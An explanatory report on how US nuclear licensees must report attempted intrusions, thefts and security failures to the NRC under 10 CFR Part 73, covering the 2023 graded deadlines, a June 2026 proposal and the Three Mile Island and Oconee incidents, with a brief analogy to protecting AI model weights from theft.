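# Reporting attempted intrusions and weakened security at nuclear sites, and what it implies for stolen AI model weights

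## What must be reported at a nuclear site, and how fast

In the United States, companies and institutions that run nuclear reactors, make reactor fuel or store spent fuel must report security events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The duty covers thefts, break-ins and failed attempts, as well as security equipment that stopped working, even if nobody took advantage of it. For most of these events, the site must telephone the NRC within 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours or 8 hours, depending on how serious and urgent the event is. For the mildest ones, it only has to make a written record within 24 hours. The requirements are in Part 73 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 73), which covers the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials.

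An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A theft of weights, like a theft of plutonium, may be impossible to reverse, so failed attempts and weakened defences should be reported early. The nuclear industry has decades of experience with rules that require such reports.

### The basic terms

A *licensee* is a company or institution with an NRC licence to run a nuclear facility or to hold or ship nuclear material. Licensees include electric utilities, universities with research reactors, fuel manufacturers and operators of spent-fuel stores. Their reporting duties differ somewhat.

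*Special nuclear material* means plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. The security rules grade it by kind and amount, from Category I, the most attractive to a thief, down to Category III. About two kilograms of plutonium, or about five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is enough for Category I. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor falls in Category III. The narrower term *strategic* special nuclear material covers plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, so it excludes ordinary power-reactor fuel.

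The reporting rules on unauthorised entry cover four kinds of zone at a nuclear site. The *protected area* is the fenced part where guards control who comes in, and the *vital areas* within it hold the equipment whose loss could endanger the public. Some sites also have a *material access area*, a vault or building that holds special nuclear material, or a *controlled access area*, a marked-off space with restricted entry, often used for less sensitive material. Entering the company's outer car park without permission does not by itself have to be reported.

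The barriers, alarms, cameras, guards and procedures that keep intruders away from material and equipment make up the site's *safeguards system*. (Elsewhere, "safeguards" can refer to international inspection under nuclear treaties.) The licensee describes this system in a *security plan*, which the NRC approves and which includes a *protective strategy* for defeating an attack. The plan also provides for *compensatory measures*, which are temporary substitutes for a failed security measure, such as a guard who stands at a stretch of fence where the alarm has failed. The plan sets a deadline for putting the substitute in place, and much of the reporting duty depends on whether the licensee met it.

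### The old rule: one hour or the log

Until 2023, Section 73.71 set out the reporting procedure and Appendix G to Part 73 listed the events to be reported, both in a form that dated from 1987. Under the procedure, which survives in an archived copy of the NRC's *Reporting of safeguards events*, a licensee that discovered a listed event had to call the NRC's operations centre within one hour and follow up with a written report within 60 days. It had to record lesser events in a log at the site within 24 hours of discovery.

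So everything turned on which list an event was on. The one-hour list in the NRC's *Appendix G to Part 73* came to this:

- any event that gave reason to believe someone had committed, attempted or credibly threatened a theft of special nuclear material, significant damage to a reactor or other sensitive facility, or tampering that interrupted a reactor's normal operation;
- the actual entry of an unauthorised person into a protected area, vital area, material access area, controlled access area or transport;
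- a failure, degradation or vulnerability in the safeguards system that could allow unauthorised or undetected access, where the licensee had not put compensatory measures in place;
- the actual or attempted introduction of contraband into a protected area, vital area, material access area or transport.

The list covered attempted theft, attempted damage and attempted smuggling of contraband, but for people crossing a boundary it named only "an actual entry". The drafters seem to have left out attempted entry deliberately, since they wrote "attempted" into the lines above and below.

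If a man cut at the protected-area fence and ran off when a patrol came by, the reporting requirement depended on what the licensee believed he intended. If it had reason to believe that he meant to steal material or wreck the reactor, the event was an attempted theft or attempted sabotage, and the licensee had to call the NRC within an hour. If it had no idea what he wanted, the event probably belonged in the log kept at the site, under Appendix G's catch-all for any other "threatened, attempted, or committed act" that could reduce the effectiveness of the safeguards system. A visitor's failed attempt to climb the fence might therefore only be logged, while a failed attempt to carry a pistol through the search lane required a call to the NRC.

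Licensees also logged failures they had handled properly, such as when an alarm zone stopped working and a guard covered it in time. If nobody covered the gap, the licensee had to call within an hour, the same deadline as for an attempted theft of plutonium.

Under § 73.71, power reactor licensees and holders of the most sensitive material had to call about everything on the one-hour list, but holders of lower-category material in many cases had to call only about theft or attempted theft.

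### Why the NRC graded the deadlines

The NRC first proposed to change this in October 2006, as a piece of a larger rule on reactor security. It finished the larger rule in March 2009 and left the reporting changes out. By then a 2005 law had given it the power to let guards at some sites carry machine guns and other restricted weapons, and it wanted to add a duty to report such weapons if they went missing. From then on the reporting changes travelled with the firearms rules. The two halves appeared together in the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2011), a proposed rule of February 2011. Supplementary proposals followed in 2013 and 2015, both about the firearms half, and the final rule came only in March 2023. Much of the delay, then, seems to have had little to do with reporting. (Cyberattack notifications, which were also in the 2011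 package, got out earlier: the NRC moved them into a separate rule and finished it in 2015.)

The 2011 document is the best source for the reasoning, because in it the NRC answered the licensees who had objected in 2006.

One part of the reasoning is that an hour is too long when a site is under attack. The 2006 draft had introduced a 15-minute call for an imminent or actual attack. The NRC conceded that it would not send forces of its own in response. It needed the call so that it could alert the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security, which informs national leaders, the military and the operators of other critical infrastructure, and so that it could warn other nuclear sites to put their guards on higher alert before anyone attacked them too. The model was the attacks of 11 September 2001, which struck several targets on one morning. On this account, the call does rather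 little for the site that makes it and mainly helps sites that might be attacked next.

That argument supports a very fast call for a narrow class of events, but not for a broken camera. For most events, the final rule allowed more time. The NRC (2023) observed that requiring every report within an hour "may not reflect the event's actual security significance". It sorted events by their significance, the urgency of notification, and the risk that the facility or material poses. It expected licensees to gain flexibility in most cases.

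One commenter asked the NRC to start the clock when the licensee concludes that an event is reportable, rather than when it discovers the event, because working out whether the rule applies can take time. The NRC refused because a later start could delay reports considerably. It also said that an event that looks innocuous at one site can look suspicious if the same thing has happened at several, and only someone who hears from all of them can notice this. The agency preferred that licensees call first and retract the report if the event turned out to be nothing. Another commenter complained that one-hour reports were "sketchy" and said that two or four hours would let sites weed out false alarms before reporting. The NRC gave much the same answer.

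The argument about patterns is a strong one, I think most readers would grant, as far as attempts and threats go.

The argument about patterns is strong for attempts and threats, where the same people may be trying several sites, but weaker for equipment failures. The NRC can learn little about other plants from a failed alarm at one, unless they use the same faulty sensor. The final rule fits this difference fairly well, since it gives equipment failures the longest deadline for a call.

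The NRC also removed the word "credible" from the old list's requirement to call about a "credible threat", reasoning that licensees cannot see classified intelligence and so cannot tell which threats are credible. Two commenters warned that sites would have to report threats of every sort. The NRC accepted that the number of calls might rise and promised to reconsider if the burden became excessive.

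One commenter read the NRC's 2006 draft as requiring a call within one hour about any improper entry or attempted entry, and pointed out that every day plant workers mistakenly try doors they have no access to. The NRC agreed, and its 2011 draft required a one-hour call about an attempted entry only if the person had malevolent intent. The 2023 rule left out the wording about intent and set a four-hour deadline for reporting attempted entry. It also extended the deadline for actual entry, which had always been one hour, to four hours.

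The NRC conceded more time for reporting but did not reduce what licensees had to report. The deadline for reporting an uncompensated security failure went from one hour to eight. The deadline for tampering that does not interrupt a reactor's operation went from four hours in the 2011 draft to eight in the final rule. Sites now had to phone in attempted entry as a separate kind of event, and reports about hostile acts and suspicious activity, which the NRC had only requested since 2001, became compulsory. Some licensees had argued that voluntary reporting of suspicious activity was working very well, but the NRC said in 2023 that what sites reported, and how promptly, had been inconsistent.

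The final rule took effect on 13 April 2023, and licensees had until 8 January 2024 to comply with the new reporting sections. The rule "removed and reserved" both § 73.71 and Appendix G, so those designations remain but have no text. Their content moved, with changes, to § 73.1200 (telephone calls), § 73.1205 (written reports) and § 73.1210 (records). The rule also added § 73.1215 on suspicious activity. The NRC estimated the cost of the whole rule, including its firearms provisions, at around $3 million.

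### The deadlines now in force

The table gives the deadlines for facilities from eCFR's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023), the government's online edition of the rule, as it stood in August 2026. The examples are invented. Shipments of nuclear material have their own deadlines, with the same four time limits for a call.

| Deadline | What the licensee must report or record | Example | Under the old rule |
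| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes, by telephone | A security response to an actual or imminent hostile action; a warning from police or government of an attack expected within 12 hours | Guards take up defensive positions as armed people cut through the fence | One hour; anything faster was voluntary |
| 1 hour, by telephone | Actual, attempted or threatened theft of special nuclear material, or significant damage to the facility | Staff find that someone has tried to remove a Category II quantity of enriched uranium from a store | One hour |
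| 4 hours, by telephone | Actual or attempted access by an unauthorised person; actual or attempted introduction of contraband; a newly found vulnerability that could defeat the protective strategy | A stranger climbs halfway up the protected-area fence and runs when guards arrive | One hour for actual entry and for contraband; usually the log for attempted entry |
| 8 hours, by telephone | A failure, degradation or vulnerability that could allow unauthorised or undetected access, with no compensatory measure in place in time | An alarm zone on the fence goes dead and no guard takes its place within the time the security plan allows | One hour |
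| 24 hours, written record only | The same kind of failure, with the compensatory measure in place in time; other acts or conditions that reduce the effectiveness of security | The same alarm zone goes dead and a guard is standing there in time | The log, within 24 hours |

The licensee must make the 15-minute and 1-hour calls "as soon as possible" and no later than the stated time, while the 4-hour and 8-hour calls only have to be made by the deadline. Most of the time limits start at the *time of discovery*, but the 15-minute limit starts when the licensee begins its security response or when the police or another government body warns it.

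The 15-minute duty applies only to power reactors, facilities with Category I material, spent-fuel stores, and a few kinds of facility that nobody has yet built. The call can be very brief. The licensee names the site, describes the type of attack (such as an armed assault or a vehicle bomb) and states whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The licensee may ask the local police for help before calling the NRC, and need not report a warning that came from the NRC. If a warning concerns an attack more than 12 hours away, the licensee has one hour to report it.

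Tampering shows how the grading works, because the reporting deadline depends on the effect of the act. If an unauthorised person interferes with equipment at a power reactor and interrupts its normal operation, the licensee must report it within one hour. The deadline is four hours if the interference could prevent the guards from carrying out the protective strategy for a *target set*, which is a group of equipment that an attacker would have to disable together to cause serious damage to the reactor or its fuel. For any other interference, it is eight hours. As the rule is worded, the person's intent doesn't affect the deadline.

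In the cases that matter most, an attempt has the same reporting deadline as a completed act. The old Appendix G already applied this principle to theft and contraband, and the 2023 rule extended it to unauthorized entry.

Events that must be reported within four hours include a guard's weapon going missing inside the protected area and, at power reactors, any suspension of security measures. They also include police responses to the site that the press is likely to ask about. The NRC explained in 2011 that it wanted to be ready when reporters called, which has little to do with danger. So the deadlines mostly follow security significance, as the NRC claimed, but not entirely.

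The licensee keeps a record of the least serious events but does not report them to anyone outside. According to § 73.1210 on eCFR, these records help the licensee track trends in its own failures and correct them. The requirements can be very specific. For example, a licensee that finds its guards' live ammunition lying loose in the protected area has to record it only if there are more than five rounds. Holders of the lower categories of material are exempt from keeping these records, and a licensee does not need to record an event it has already reported to the NRC by telephone.

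Suspicious activity has its own deadline outside this scale, four hours from discovery. It applies if someone photographs the fence from a public road, flies a drone near the plant or questions staff about the guards' routines, and the licensee judges this to be suspicious. The licensee must then call the local police, the FBI, the NRC and, if an aircraft was involved, the local air traffic control tower, in that order. The NRC comes third, although it is the main audience for reports of physical security events.

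In March 2026 the NRC extended all of these duties to plants it licenses under Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors.

### The June 2026 proposal

These deadlines may not last long in their present form. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and which asks in particular for reactor security rules that "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The NRC (2026) published its proposal for the security rules in June 2026. It runs to 253 pages, by the count of the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, and covers four subjects:

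- drug and alcohol testing and fatigue limits for staff;
- security at spent-fuel stores;
- physical security at reactors and material sites;
- the handling of classified information.

Event notifications come under physical security, together with access checks, cybersecurity, the protection of sensitive security information, and training. The changes generally move away from prescriptive requirements, which specify what a site must do, and towards performance-based ones, which specify what its security must achieve and leave the method more open. The NRC also expects benefits from streamlining processes, with notifications as its example. It says the changes resolve industry concerns from recent rulemakings, presumably including the 2023 reporting rule. In the NRC's announcement, its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the existing security regulations reflect "the threats and technologies of the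 past".

The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of it going to industry. Changes to reporting can account for little of this. The agency had estimated the added cost of the entire 2023 rule at about $3 million, so even reversing that rule completely would contribute a very small part of the total. Any case for changing the reporting deadlines has to rest on something other than money, such as the distraction of making calls that turn out not to matter.

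The planned date for the final rule has been slipping. In February 2026, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed it as 23 November 2026. By May, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the NRC's schedule, listed 11 January 2027. The most recent timetable, the Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), is dated 1 September and gives 12 January 2027. It also records that public comments closed on 27 July, the original deadline, although on 17 July the NRC had released a document titled *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026).

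The January date could easily move again. The same September timetable listed 20 October for a rule on contested licensing hearings, but the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC published it on 3 November. Until a final security rule takes effect, licensees must still meet the deadlines in the table.

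## Recognising an attempted intrusion or theft

Before a licensee can meet any of these deadlines, someone on shift has to decide what has happened. If a patrol finds a hole in the protected-area fence, the cause could be an attempted theft, an attempt to get in for some other reason, a test of how fast the guards respond, or accidental damage from a maintenance crew's mower. The cause determines which report the licensee makes, if any.

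The NRC added eighteen definitions to Part 73 in 2023, mostly about firearms, but did not define "attempt" or "reason to believe", and much of this decision depends on those terms. Regulatory Guide 5.62, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (revision 3, 2024), explains them most fully. Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff will accept. They aren't binding, but a licensee that uses another method must be able to justify it.

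### When the clock starts

For most events, the deadline runs from the *time of discovery*, which is when a "cognizant individual" observes, identifies or hears about a security-significant event. The rule defines a cognizant individual as anyone whose position, experience or training should enable them to understand that the event harms security.

In its guide, the NRC expects licensees to designate particular people, typically supervisors or managers, and recommends naming them in the site's procedures, so even an experienced guard who seems to qualify may not count. The official time of discovery can therefore be later than when somebody first noticed the problem. If a guard sees the hole at 2.00 and the designated supervisor hears about it at 2.20, a four-hour deadline expires at 6.20. Twenty minutes matters little when the limit is four hours, but it is a third of the time allowed for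 reporting an attempted theft. A licensee that designates few people gives itself more time, at least for events that junior staff notice first.

Once the clock has started, the shift can watch the camera footage and question people, but it has to reach a conclusion before the deadline for that kind of event. If it still can't tell, NRC staff advise it to call anyway, since it can withdraw the report later. They also advise checking the categories in order of urgency, starting with whether the event requires a 15-minute call, then considering the longer deadlines, and turning to the log and the suspicious activity rule only if no call is due.

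The guide makes an exception when someone gained access to the site by lying about their background. In that case, the time of discovery is when the licensee finishes assessing why the person lied, which could be days after it found the lie.

### Attempted theft, damage and threats

A licensee must call within an hour if there is "reason to believe" that someone has stolen special nuclear material, significantly damaged the facility, stopped a reactor by tampering with it, or caused an accidental chain reaction at a Category I site by tampering. The same deadline applies if someone has attempted or threatened any of these.

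"Reason to believe" is a fairly low standard. The licensee doesn't have to know who the person was or prove what he wanted. But the belief has to be about theft or damage, and a hole in the fence only suggests that somebody wanted to get in. If the hole is next to a store of enriched uranium, or the intruder dropped explosives as he ran, the licensee probably has reason to believe that he intended theft or damage. Apart from one example about explosives, the guide has no example of an attempted theft, so staff on shift have to reason from cases about bombs and vehicles.

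If force is involved, the deadline may be 15 minutes. The test is whether there is an imminent or actual *hostile action*, which the NRC defines as the use of force to damage the site, steal material, take hostages or intimidate the licensee into breaking its licence conditions. The guide's examples include:

- shots from outside that hit the facility and put people in immediate danger;
- people or vehicles that force their way into the protected area;
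- an attempt to break through or get around a vehicle barrier that the site's security plan relies on;
- the kidnapping of an employee's family, away from the site, to make the employee break the law.

None of these examples requires the shift to know the attacker's ultimate aim. Protesters are harder to classify, because the NRC's definition excludes protest and civil disobedience. Demonstrators who cut through the fence and walk in with a banner have forced their way into the protected area, but they are also committing civil disobedience. A shift that can't tell demonstrators from attackers in the dark should presumably call within 15 minutes and correct the report later.

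Threats are easier to classify, because the licensee doesn't have to decide whether to believe them. If an anonymous caller says there is a bomb in the turbine hall and nothing else supports the claim, the licensee has an hour to report it. NRC staff doubt that a site has the means to judge a bomb threat in that time, and they want the licensee to report the threat first and the result of any search afterwards. The licensee also has an hour if the police or another government body warns of an attack that is more than 12 hours away or whose timing is unknown.

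Intent matters most for tampering, because NRC staff treat it as part of the rule even though the text doesn't mention it. A technician who stops a reactor by operating the wrong switch appears to have carried out an unauthorised operation that interrupts the plant. Under the guide, a licensee that concludes within the hour that this was an honest mistake should record the event instead of reporting it under the security rule, though it may still have to report the shutdown under the NRC's safety rules. If the licensee can't rule out malice within the hour, it has to call the NRC.

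### The separate duty to report attempted theft of material

Part 74 of the regulations covers accounting for nuclear material, that is, how much a licensee has, where it is and whether any is missing. Under § 74.11, a licensee must notify the NRC within one hour of discovering a loss, theft or attempted theft of special nuclear material, including an attempt it only believes took place.

The duty in § 74.11 overlaps with the one-hour duty in § 73.1200 but covers smaller amounts. According to the NRC's guide, § 73.1200 applies only above 15 grams of plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or above 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to less than 10 per cent. Section 74.11 applies to licensees that hold as little as one gram. A laboratory with a few grams of plutonium therefore doesn't have to report an attempted intrusion under § 73.1200, but it does have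 to report an attempt to steal the plutonium under § 74.11.

The accounting rule, § 74.11, also covers loss without any sign of theft. If an inventory shows that a container is missing, the licensee must call within an hour, even if it has no reason to suspect an intruder. Section 73.1200 has no equivalent for fixed sites, since its one-hour list requires a belief that somebody stole or tried to steal the material. Between them, the two rules cover a theft whether guards and alarms detect the thief or accountants find that material is missing. Section 74.11 exempts ordinary inventory differences, the small discrepancies between measured and recorded amounts that occur at any plant handling powders and liquids.

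A licensee that has reported an event under § 73.1200 doesn't have to repeat the report under § 74.11. The 2023 rule kept that arrangement and only updated the cross-reference.

### Attempted access

The current eCFR text of the four-hour duty to report attempted entry covers "the attempted access of an unauthorized person" to a protected area, vital area, material access area or controlled access area. It doesn't use the words "reason to believe" or mention a purpose. The licensee needs to know whether the person had authorisation and whether he was trying to enter one of those areas. A man who cuts halfway through the protected-area fence and runs away meets both conditions, whether he meant to steal something or was acting on a dare.

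This fixes the most common problem with the old rule, under which a site might have only logged the same man's attempt because nobody knew what he wanted. Now, not knowing his purpose can delay the report to the NRC by at most three hours, the difference between the deadlines for reporting an attempted theft and an attempted entry.

It is less clear whether an innocent purpose removes the duty to report. The guide's list of events for which a licensee may need to judge intent includes tampering and contraband but not attempted access, which suggests that a harmless motive does not excuse a licensee from reporting an attempt to get in. However, the NRC describes the list as incomplete, and § 73.1200 lets a licensee withdraw a report if the police find no malevolent intent. The more natural reading is that the licensee should report the student on a dare and perhaps withdraw the report afterwards.

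The word "unauthorized" narrows the duty more. NRC staff do not count someone as unauthorised if he got a site pass by hiding a criminal record or inventing a work history, because the licensee did approve him. They recommend that the licensee record the case as a weakness in its access checks. So the licensee must call to report an attempted or actual entry when a teenager climbs the fence, but not when a spy who lied to get his job walks through the gate.

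Two other provisions partly close this gap. If signs suggest that the person tampered with equipment or tried to steal material, the licensee must reconsider whether the one-hour and four-hour reporting duties apply. If the licensee tells the police that an employee or contractor may be involved in terrorism or crime, it must also tell the NRC within four hours, even if the information is unsubstantiated. Both provisions depend on somebody becoming suspicious of a colleague who has a valid pass.

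For contraband, intent does decide whether the licensee calls the NRC or only records the event. If guards find a pistol in a bag at the entrance and conclude that its owner forgot it was there, the licensee only records it. (NRC staff regard such a find as a sign that the guards are doing their job well.) If a delivery driver has a permit for a concealed weapon and declares the weapon before entering the protected area, it is not contraband. If he fails to declare it, the guide tells the licensee to call the NRC. The guide makes no exception there for a driver who forgot, which seems inconsistent with the advice about the bag.

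The table lists more cases in which one added fact changes the outcome. Most come from the guide, and the last column applies the rule to a variation on each case.

| What the shift finds | What the licensee does | What would change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hunter on company land outside the protected area | Nothing | He was watching the guards: suspicious activity, four hours |
| An approved worker follows a colleague through a security door against procedure | Records it within 24 hours | The person had no approval to enter the area: four hours |
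| An employee loses a badge away from the site, and the badge stops working whenever its owner leaves | Nothing | A stranger tries to get in with it: four hours |
| A lorry scrapes a required vehicle barrier in a minor accident | Makes no one-hour call | The impact weakens the barrier: one hour. The driver was trying to break through: 15 minutes |
| A worker disables an alarm by mistake | Records it within 24 hours | He did it deliberately, and it could stop guards from protecting a target set: four hours |

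### Suspicious activity and innocent events

Activity that falls short of an attempt might still be preparation for one. The NRC justifies § 73.1215 by arguing that terrorists' methods change but their planning goes through predictable stages, including gathering information and watching the target. The police have their best chance of stopping an attack during those stages, so nuclear sites report suspicious activity to them before telling the NRC.

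One of the rule's examples is a challenge to the site's "security systems and procedures". This is close to attempted access, but the difference seems to be whether the person was trying to get in. Someone who shakes the fence in three places and waits each time to see how long the guards take to arrive has challenged the system without attempting to enter. If he starts to climb, the event becomes attempted access, and the licensee reports it under § 73.1200 instead. It doesn't have to report the event under both rules.

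Licensees must report both attempted access and suspicious activity within four hours, so confusing the two rarely delays the initial report much. But a licensee that reports attempted access must also send the NRC a written report within 60 days, which the suspicious activity rule does not require. This gives the licensee a small reason to classify a doubtful case as suspicious activity.

Within the four hours, the licensee may ask the local police what they know about the person or the car. Asking doesn't mean the licensee has judged the activity suspicious, and it doesn't have to report activity it judges to be innocent. The rule allows for local knowledge. For example, staff at a plant beside a popular fishing lake will know that most people with binoculars are looking at birds.

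The NRC said in 2023 that it did not intend to dispute a licensee's conclusion about whether an event was suspicious. Its inspectors would instead check whether the site had procedures, trained its staff, kept up its contacts with the police and FBI, and followed the reporting process. This is a sensible way to get people to report things they are unsure of, but it also means that a site which tends to judge everything innocent is unlikely to be penalised for it if it passes those checks. The NRC did not say the same about attempted entry or attempted theft.

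Enrichment plants that use classified technology have their own list of suspicious activities, because the NRC worries about the theft of information as well as material at these plants. The list includes visitors who deliberately leave a tour group, people who make unauthorised recordings of the equipment, and people who ask knowledgeable staff how the plant protects its classified information. Factories that make ordinary reactor fuel do not have to report suspicious activity, because the NRC considers the risk from their material too low.

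### What the industry objected to

The NRC counted only 18 comment submissions on the whole rulemaking: eight from private citizens, five from licensees, three from two industry organisations, and one each from a federal agency and a congressman. Most were generally supportive. On attempts, the clearest objection was still the one from 2006 about plant workers who try the wrong door, which the NRC eventually addressed by lengthening the deadline.

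The agency made other concessions that affect the reporting of attempts without changing the word itself. The draft had let a licensee withdraw a report only if the event was "invalid". In response to comments, the NRC extended this to events that had happened but were not reportable, which helps a site that reports an apparent intruder and later identifies him as a lost contractor. The NRC official Andrea Kock wrote in *Response to Industry Concerns on Supplement to SECY-18-0058*, a letter answering the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, that the agency had also relaxed the reporting times in some cases in response to comments. The agency kept its graded approach to deciding which licensees the new duties would cover.

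The argument continued after the rule came out. In workshops and industry meetings in 2023, licensees pointed to apparent inconsistencies in the guide and asked for clarification, and the NRC revised it in 2024 in response. One unclear point was the definition of contraband, which includes "disease-causing agents". Read literally, together with the duty to report attempts, the definition could imply that guards must be able to detect a vial of bacteria in a lunch box. The NRC staff replied that they had not meant this and were considering whether to amend the rule.

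Through all of this, the NRC never defined an attempt more narrowly. That was probably wise, because a precise definition would have to say what an intruder must do before his act counts as an attempt, and staff on shift often see only the hole he left.

### Three Mile Island, February 1993

Shortly before seven on the morning of 7 February 1993, a man drove a car past the entrance to the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and crashed through a gate in the protected-area fence. He then drove through a roll-up door into the turbine building of Unit 1, which was running. He left the car and hid. The plant declared a site area emergency, the second-highest of the four emergency levels. Guards and police took about four hours to find him in the building. He was unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. An NRC team investigated the intrusion and published its report as NUREG-1485.

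In the first minutes, the shift knew only that a vehicle had forced its way to a building beside an operating reactor. It did not know whether the car held explosives, whether the driver had companions, or what he wanted. By the time it learned most of this, every deadline for a security call, old or new, had passed or nearly passed.

Under the 1987 rule then in force, this uncertainty did not affect the reporting deadline. An unauthorised person had actually entered the protected area, and that alone required a call within an hour. A belief that he meant to damage the reactor would have led to the same deadline.

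Today the licensee would have 15 minutes to call the NRC. The NRC lists forced entry into the protected area by a vehicle as an example of a hostile action, so the shift would not have to judge the driver's motives before reporting it. The shift could still call the local police, start defending the site and notify state officials first, even if that took more than 15 minutes. It could also report the emergency and the intrusion in the same call. If the licensee later discovered that the man was unarmed, it would add that to the report, but this would not mean it had been wrong to make the report.

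If the fence had stopped the car, it would have been much less clear whether the old rule required a report. The driver would only have attempted to enter, so the licensee would have had to infer from the way he drove whether he was attempting sabotage. Most shifts would surely have decided that he was and called.

### Oconee, November 2023

A similar incident happened thirty years later at the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina. The NRC had required vehicle barriers at reactors since 1994, partly because of the Three Mile Island intrusion. According to press reports from the time, a driver tried to enter Oconee through its exit on the evening of 2 November 2023, and a pop-up barrier stopped the car. The driver then took another track on the property, broke through a fence and left. Police found him the next day. The car apparently never reached the protected area.

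When the event happened, the new rule had already deleted the old reporting sections, but licensees did not have to comply with the new ones until the following January. A 15-minute call was therefore still voluntary. Duke Energy, which runs Oconee, was presumably still working from procedures written for the old rule. Under those procedures, the company could record a failed entry by a driver of unknown purpose in the log, unless it had reason to believe that he was attempting to damage the plant.

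Today's rule would classify the event by whether the vehicle barrier was *required*. An attempt to breach a required barrier must be reported within 15 minutes. A barrier is required if the site needs it to carry out its protective strategy. This can include a barrier well outside the protected area if the licensee's security plan relies on it as part of an early warning system. The people on shift would have to know whether the barrier at Oconee's exit qualified, but an outsider can't tell because security plans are not public.

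If the barrier was not a required one, the shift would ask whether the driver was trying to reach the protected area. If he was, he had attempted access, and the licensee must report it within four hours. If he was only trying to get onto the company's land, the NRC does not count that as attempted access, and the licensee would have to judge whether the activity was suspicious. Driving at a closed barrier and leaving through a fence would be hard to explain innocently, and the licensee must also report suspicious activity within four hours. Even if it decided the activity was not suspicious, it would have to notify the NRC within four hours because it had called the police.

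## Judging when weakened security must be reported

Sometimes a shift finds that a security measure has failed but sees no sign of an intruder. For example, an alarm has stopped working, a lock won't engage, a guard is missing from a post, or staff have stopped following a search procedure. The shift then has to decide whether to call the NRC within eight hours or only record the failure within 24. A few kinds of failure require a call sooner than eight hours.

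### The test for an eight-hour call

Section 73.1200(g) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events* (2023) requires licensees to report within eight hours "any failure, degradation, or vulnerability in a security or safeguards system". The duty applies only if the weakness could let an unauthorised person or contraband into the zones that the rule protects and the licensee did not put a compensatory measure in place within the required time.

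The shift first asks whether anything has failed, degraded or turned out to be vulnerable. NRC staff defined these words broadly in their 1987 guide to the old rule. A failure or degradation can involve people and procedures as well as equipment, so a guard who lets colleagues through the search lane unsearched counts as much as a broken metal detector. A vulnerability is a flaw that was there all along, such as an unnoticed gap under the fence. Occasional false alarms don't count, but a sensor that goes off whenever it's windy does once the operators can no longer rely on it.

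Next, the shift asks whether the weakness could allow unauthorised or undetected access. Either is enough, and the shift doesn't need evidence that anyone used the gap. If a vital-area door has a broken lock and a working alarm, a stranger could still get in, though the guards would know. Some failures don't meet this test. If one of a site's two alarm stations loses its screens, staff at the other can still watch the fence, and in 1987 NRC staff asked only for a log entry.

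The last question is whether a substitute was in place in time. If not, the licensee must call the NRC; otherwise, § 73.1210(c) requires only a record within 24 hours. The two provisions describe almost the same failures, so whether the licensee must call or only keep a record can depend on the minute a guard reached his post.

Section 73.1210(c) also covers failures that could let explosives past a required vehicle barrier, but § 73.1200(g) doesn't mention them. The NRC staff's 2024 guide partly fills this gap by giving a badly designed vehicle barrier as an example of a problem to report by phone within eight hours.

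### What counts as a substitute

The site's security plan, which is not public, sets the time allowed for putting a substitute in place. In 1987, NRC staff generally allowed ten minutes from discovery, but current plans may differ. The NRC has since replaced the staff's guide, though it is still useful for its detail on what a substitute has to do.

If an alarm zone stopped working, the licensee could use backup detection equipment or post a "dedicated observer". The observer did not have to be a guard, but had to see the whole affected area, be able to talk to the alarm station, and have no other duties. A broken lock required an armed guard, presumably because an observer can't stop anyone. Portable lights or low-light cameras were enough for a dark stretch of fence.

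The person also had to be capable of doing the job. NRC staff said that a guard who falls asleep, as some did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 2007, leaves the failure uncompensated. They also said that a sensor that shows only whether a door's bolt is in place could not replace the door's proper alarm, because the sensor is not tamper-resistant.

Posting extra people did not always remove the licensee's duty to report. If the whole intrusion detection system lost mains power and had no backup supply, the licensee was supposed to post people within ten minutes, but it still had to report the loss within an hour.

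For several kinds of failure, the licensee also had to search the affected area immediately, because even a prompt guard arrives a few minutes after the alarm fails, and someone may have come through by then.

The lighter duty for compensated failures gives licensees a reason to keep spare staff and equipment ready. No licensee can prevent every alarm failure, and the 1987 guide noted that the NRC did not ordinarily cite licensees for equipment failures that happened despite reasonable maintenance. But a licensee can control how quickly it covers the gap, and if it does so in time, it avoids both the call and the written report due within 60 days of the call. Covering the gap quickly also improves security, because an intruder has much less opportunity in eight minutes than in a whole night.

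However, the licensee has an incentive to cover the gap quickly, but not necessarily to repair the equipment. Neither § 73.1200(g) nor § 73.1210 sets a deadline for fixing the alarm. The licensee could post an observer at the same dead zone for a month without having to call anyone. It must record what it has done to correct the fault, and an inspector may ask why the repair is taking so long, but the delay does not by itself require a report.

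### An alarm zone that fails at 02:00

Suppose that one alarm zone on the protected-area fence stops working at 02:00 and that the site's plan allows ten minutes to post a guard, a figure taken from the 1987 guide. Except where noted in the table, the supervisor responsible for reporting learns of the failure immediately.

| What happens | What the licensee must do | Latest time |
| --- | --- | --- |
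| A guard takes up the post at 02:08 | Record the failure | 02:00 the next day |
| The guard arrives at 02:14 | Call the NRC about an uncompensated failure | 10:00 |
| Nobody notices the failure until 09:00 | Call the NRC about an uncompensated failure | 17:00 |
| Nobody notices until 09:00, and at 09:30 a patrol finds a stranger's footprints inside the fence | Call the NRC about an unauthorised entry | 13:30 |

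The guard in the second row takes only six minutes longer to arrive than the one in the first, and the fence is hardly less safe, but only the second case requires the licensee to make a phone call and write a report. Any fixed limit will treat some nearly identical cases differently, and this gives the shift a reason to record the guard's arrival as earlier than it was.

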